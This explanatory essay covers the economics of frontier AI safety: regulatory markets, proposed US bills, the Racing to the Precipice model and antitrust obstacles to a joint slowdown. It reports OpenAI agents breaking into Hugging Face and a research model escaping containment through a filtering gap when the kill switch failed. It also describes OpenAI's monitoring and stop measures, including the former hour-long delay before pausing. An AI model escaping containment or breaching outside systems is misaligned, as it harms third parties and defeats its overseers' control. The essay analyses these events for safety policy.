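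Private regulators may compete for clients by being lenient. A company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards will look for a regulator that doesn't require them, so a strict regulator may lose clients. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must keep checking private regulators against the results it set, and make rules that protect the integrity of the market. A regulator could lose its licence if its clients did too much harm.

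Whether a private regulator stays strict depends on its chance of being caught if it is lenient. Suppose leniency brings the regulator an extra $5 million in profit a year, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. It will stay strict only if a year of leniency carries more than a one-in-eight chance of losing the licence.

For common harms, such as fraud, a government can measure results well enough to reach that figure. The risk of catastrophe is much harder to measure. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the lenient regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record. The government would instead have to judge how each regulator tests its clients' models, which requires much of the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge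 that regulatory markets won't suit every case, and frontier models may be one of the exceptions.

How private inspectors get paid also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much each contributed, but all of them would be easy to copy for AI.

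A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would copy only part of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would prevent a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't seem to prevent it from hiring a different evaluator the next year, which is how a factory in Gujarat could punish an honest auditor.

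### The proposals before Congress

In December 2026 the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three serious proposals, one of which, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would mainly make unsafe conduct costlier:

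| Proposal | What could make safe conduct cheaper | What makes unsafe conduct costlier |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Competition between outside verifiers could lower the price of testing | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval gives the company a clear answer before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators do some of the testing, against published standards | Binding standards, civil penalties, emergency orders, and liability when a model harms outsiders |

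The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a regulatory market. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would have less to measure the verifiers against than Hadfield and Clark want. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes an earlier draft, from June 2026, that also gave the verifiers a liability shield. A verifier that can't be sued for missing a danger has one less reason to be strict. The same draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with limits of $1 million to $3 million in the state laws.

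Its sponsors did try to lower companies' costs in another way. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Companies would have saved money on lawyers and paperwork however safe their models were, but making those models safer would have cost just as much. The revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place.

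The SAFE AI Act would do most to close the gap between *L* and *H*, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, also promises companies "clear rules" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The timing weakens that promise, because the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies would therefore face the strongest penalty long before they had the rules for avoiding it.

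None of the three appears to offer developers a safe harbour. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 critique of another proposed federal framework, argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would put consequences behind a company's other duties. It also warns that a required government assessment restrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff to keep up with new models. It suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. Rejecting a blanket safe harbour seems right for frontier models, because a company that could cause a billion dollars of damage should not be able to cap its liability by following a checklist.

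Less prominent measures would make safe conduct easier. In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a provision in the June draft that would extend existing liability protections for sharing information about cyberattacks. If one company discovered a new way of hijacking agents, the others could block it without having to discover it themselves, perhaps by being attacked.

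The three main bills cover frontier models, so they don't help a small company that runs a booking agent without a sandbox. A limited safe harbour would suit that company better than a frontier developer, because the possible harm is smaller and a lawsuit could close the business. Lawmakers could protect small builders from punitive damages if they can show from their logs that a recognised sandbox was running when the harm occurred. A court could check this much more easily than it could judge whether a company "substantially complies" with a framework.

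## When safety costs time or capability: competition between AI companies

Android's developers found that a safer programming language also saved them time. The safeguards that the most capable AI models need rarely save time, and a company that adopts them may have rivals that do not. AI researchers often call what a company gives up for safety the alignment tax. It can be money, time, or capability that the company removes from a model or never builds.

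A company can often choose whether to give up money, time or capability for safety. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a project needs, the company can buy 20% more computing, extend the project from ten weeks to twelve, or train a weaker model in the original ten.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI lost mainly money and time after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Many jobs involving Astra, the company's next model, also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

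OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" but doesn't state a sum. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between jobs. To save computing, OpenAI runs a simple detector on the model's internal activity at every step and sends only suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computing.

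OpenAI had partly committed to this delay in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger, and on 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. The delay was fairly short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that people were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

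A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model had found a gap in the filtering around a restricted training environment, and that the kill switch failed.

OpenAI then added several permanent measures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this document a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's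 output within 35 seconds of an order.

Those 35 seconds cover only the last step. Under the August arrangements, the monitoring system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so an agent could have continued for an hour. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically, without that wait, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

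There seems to be no public figure for how much the later measures slowed OpenAI. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, but neither stopped all of the company's work, so its next models may be delayed by less than that. The delay could also be longer, because the largest run stayed on hold after the first pause ended.

### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese company Moonshot paid in capability. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. It can't recall a model afterwards or stop users from removing its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training. The company then tested how well several models could exploit real software flaws:

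| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal lowered Moonshot's score on this test by 9.5 percentage points and eliminated its lead over DeepSeek. Most customers probably won't notice. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Constantin gives no coding score for the version trained without the removal, so that version may have been slightly better at coding too. The customers who lose most are security researchers who would have used the model to find and fix flaws.

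The safety benefit was also limited. An attacker using the released model fails on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but still solves more than twice as many as an attacker using Kimi K3. Moonshot had good reason to change the model itself, since its other safeguards had been weak. NIST reported that when the US and UK governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

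*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the hacking risk. A delay gives software makers time to fix flaws, but the model keeps its full hacking ability when the weights come out.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can lead companies to give up safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

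A team's score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk to everyone therefore depends only on the winner's safety level.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

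Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins some close races that it would have lost. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too.

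To find where this stops, suppose a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would already have won 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example, *s* is 1 / (1 × 2), or 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected value is 0.25, half what it would be if both chose complete safety. Yet neither team can do better by changing its safety level while the other team's stays the same, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

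Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. Together the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
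| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this example, the race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. It is safer when teams are less hostile to each other or their capabilities vary more, because a team then gains less from cutting corners. The risk is higher when teams know how capable they or their rivals are than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

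AI companies publish their test scores, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than the left. The result concerns knowledge of capability, so it doesn't count against laws that require companies to disclose their safeguards, such as California's SB 53.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If better tools halved that loss, then by the same reasoning the teams would settle at twice the safety level, and the two teams in the example would choose complete safety. Five teams would only go from 0.2 to 0.4, and the loss would have to fall to a fifth of its original size before they chose complete safety. Safeguards that lower the score less therefore help even in a race, but the more rivals there are, the smaller the loss has to be.

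The model also has a single prize and no customers, whereas real companies sell a series of products to buyers who may prefer reliable ones. Commenters in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, argued that teams need some safety just to make a system effective in the real world. They also suggested adding a regulator to the model.

Accidents in the model are also all or nothing, whereas a real company can survive an accident and then face lawsuits, repairs and lost time. Competition does not always prevent a company from stopping, since OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without any agreement from its rivals. But both pauses followed escapes, so they are good evidence that a company will accept delays for safety after an accident, and much weaker evidence that it will accept enough delay beforehand.

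### Whether customers and courts already reward safety

If customers prefer safe products and courts make companies pay for harm, the safe path may cost companies less than the unsafe one, even without new rules. Moonshot's decision gives this view some support, since the company gave up capability and still had a competitive product to sell. But the US government had accused Moonshot of using banned chips and was putting pressure on it, so customers may not have been its main concern.

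Customers have less reason to reward safety that protects other people. Less than two months after its agents harmed Hugging Face, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve, partly because computing power was scarce. Some customers may have left over the incident, but not enough to give OpenAI spare capacity.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The total expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth $1 billion to society.

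People inside the companies also doubt that the market rewards enough caution. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These employees know the pressure first-hand, even if blaming competition is convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down. Customers and courts probably give companies enough reason to fix faults that hurt paying users, but too little to prevent rare disasters or harm to third parties.

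### How common rules change the race

A rule that binds every team removes much of the penalty for being careful. Suppose the law requires both teams in the example to choose a safety level of at least 0.9. Both scores fall by the same amount, so each team still wins half the time. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%, which raises each team's expected value from 0.25 to 0.45. Neither team would have stayed at 0.9 on its own.

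A company can therefore have an honest reason to ask for rules that will cost it money. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, which the main bills before Congress would also require. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared such rules to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no maker of generic drugs could enter the market.

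The critics have a point, because the same rule can burden a small company much more than a large one. A $20 million testing programme costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for its main duties, or by paying for the tests. An exemption should also depend on what the model can do, since a small company could train a dangerous model.

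National rules also don't apply to foreign rivals. If only one of the two teams has to choose a safety level of 0.9, the other does best by choosing about 0.75, and wins 64% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 20%, worse than with a common rule but much better than the original 50%. The unregulated team takes more care than before because its rival is no longer cutting corners. This result comes from a very simple model, but it weakens the argument that safety rules are useless unless every country adopts them. The regulated company and its government might still object to the rules, because they leave the company more likely to lose than its rival. The Trump administration has been open about wanting American companies to outpace Chinese ones.

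### Why antitrust law complicates a joint slowdown

Companies could try to agree on a common rule themselves. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could leave customers with worse products for the same price.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

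The plaintiffs object to private agreements that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation. They argue that companies can act responsibly in a competitive market. This is close to the view that the market already rewards safety, and it has the same weakness when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

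The court may have to decide whether there was an agreement at all, since four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. It may also have to decide how far safety can justify restricting competition. Courts judge many kinds of cooperation by weighing their effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

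Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case could discourage cooperation, because companies now have to consider the risk of a lawsuit when they join a safety agreement.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to provide an antitrust exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. This suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that gives safety researchers more time could also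 protect the leading companies' profits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Another wanted regulation before harm occurs, arguing that the major developers had "already proven" that their incentives do not keep people safe.

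Companies could use these existing routes for narrow agreements. A promise to test containment before every training run would be easier to defend than a promise not to train a larger model before June, because the testing promise leaves each company free to go as fast as it safely can. A review letter might take too long for a broader slowdown, since a company could release a new model while waiting for the answer.

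An agreement would also need inspection. In the two-team example, a team that promised complete safety could secretly lower its safety to 0.9 and raise its expected value from 0.5 to 0.54. If rivals inspected each other, they would learn about each other's capabilities, which could worsen the race and help them coordinate prices or releases. A government evaluator could check each company's safeguards without passing on what it learned to the company's rivals.
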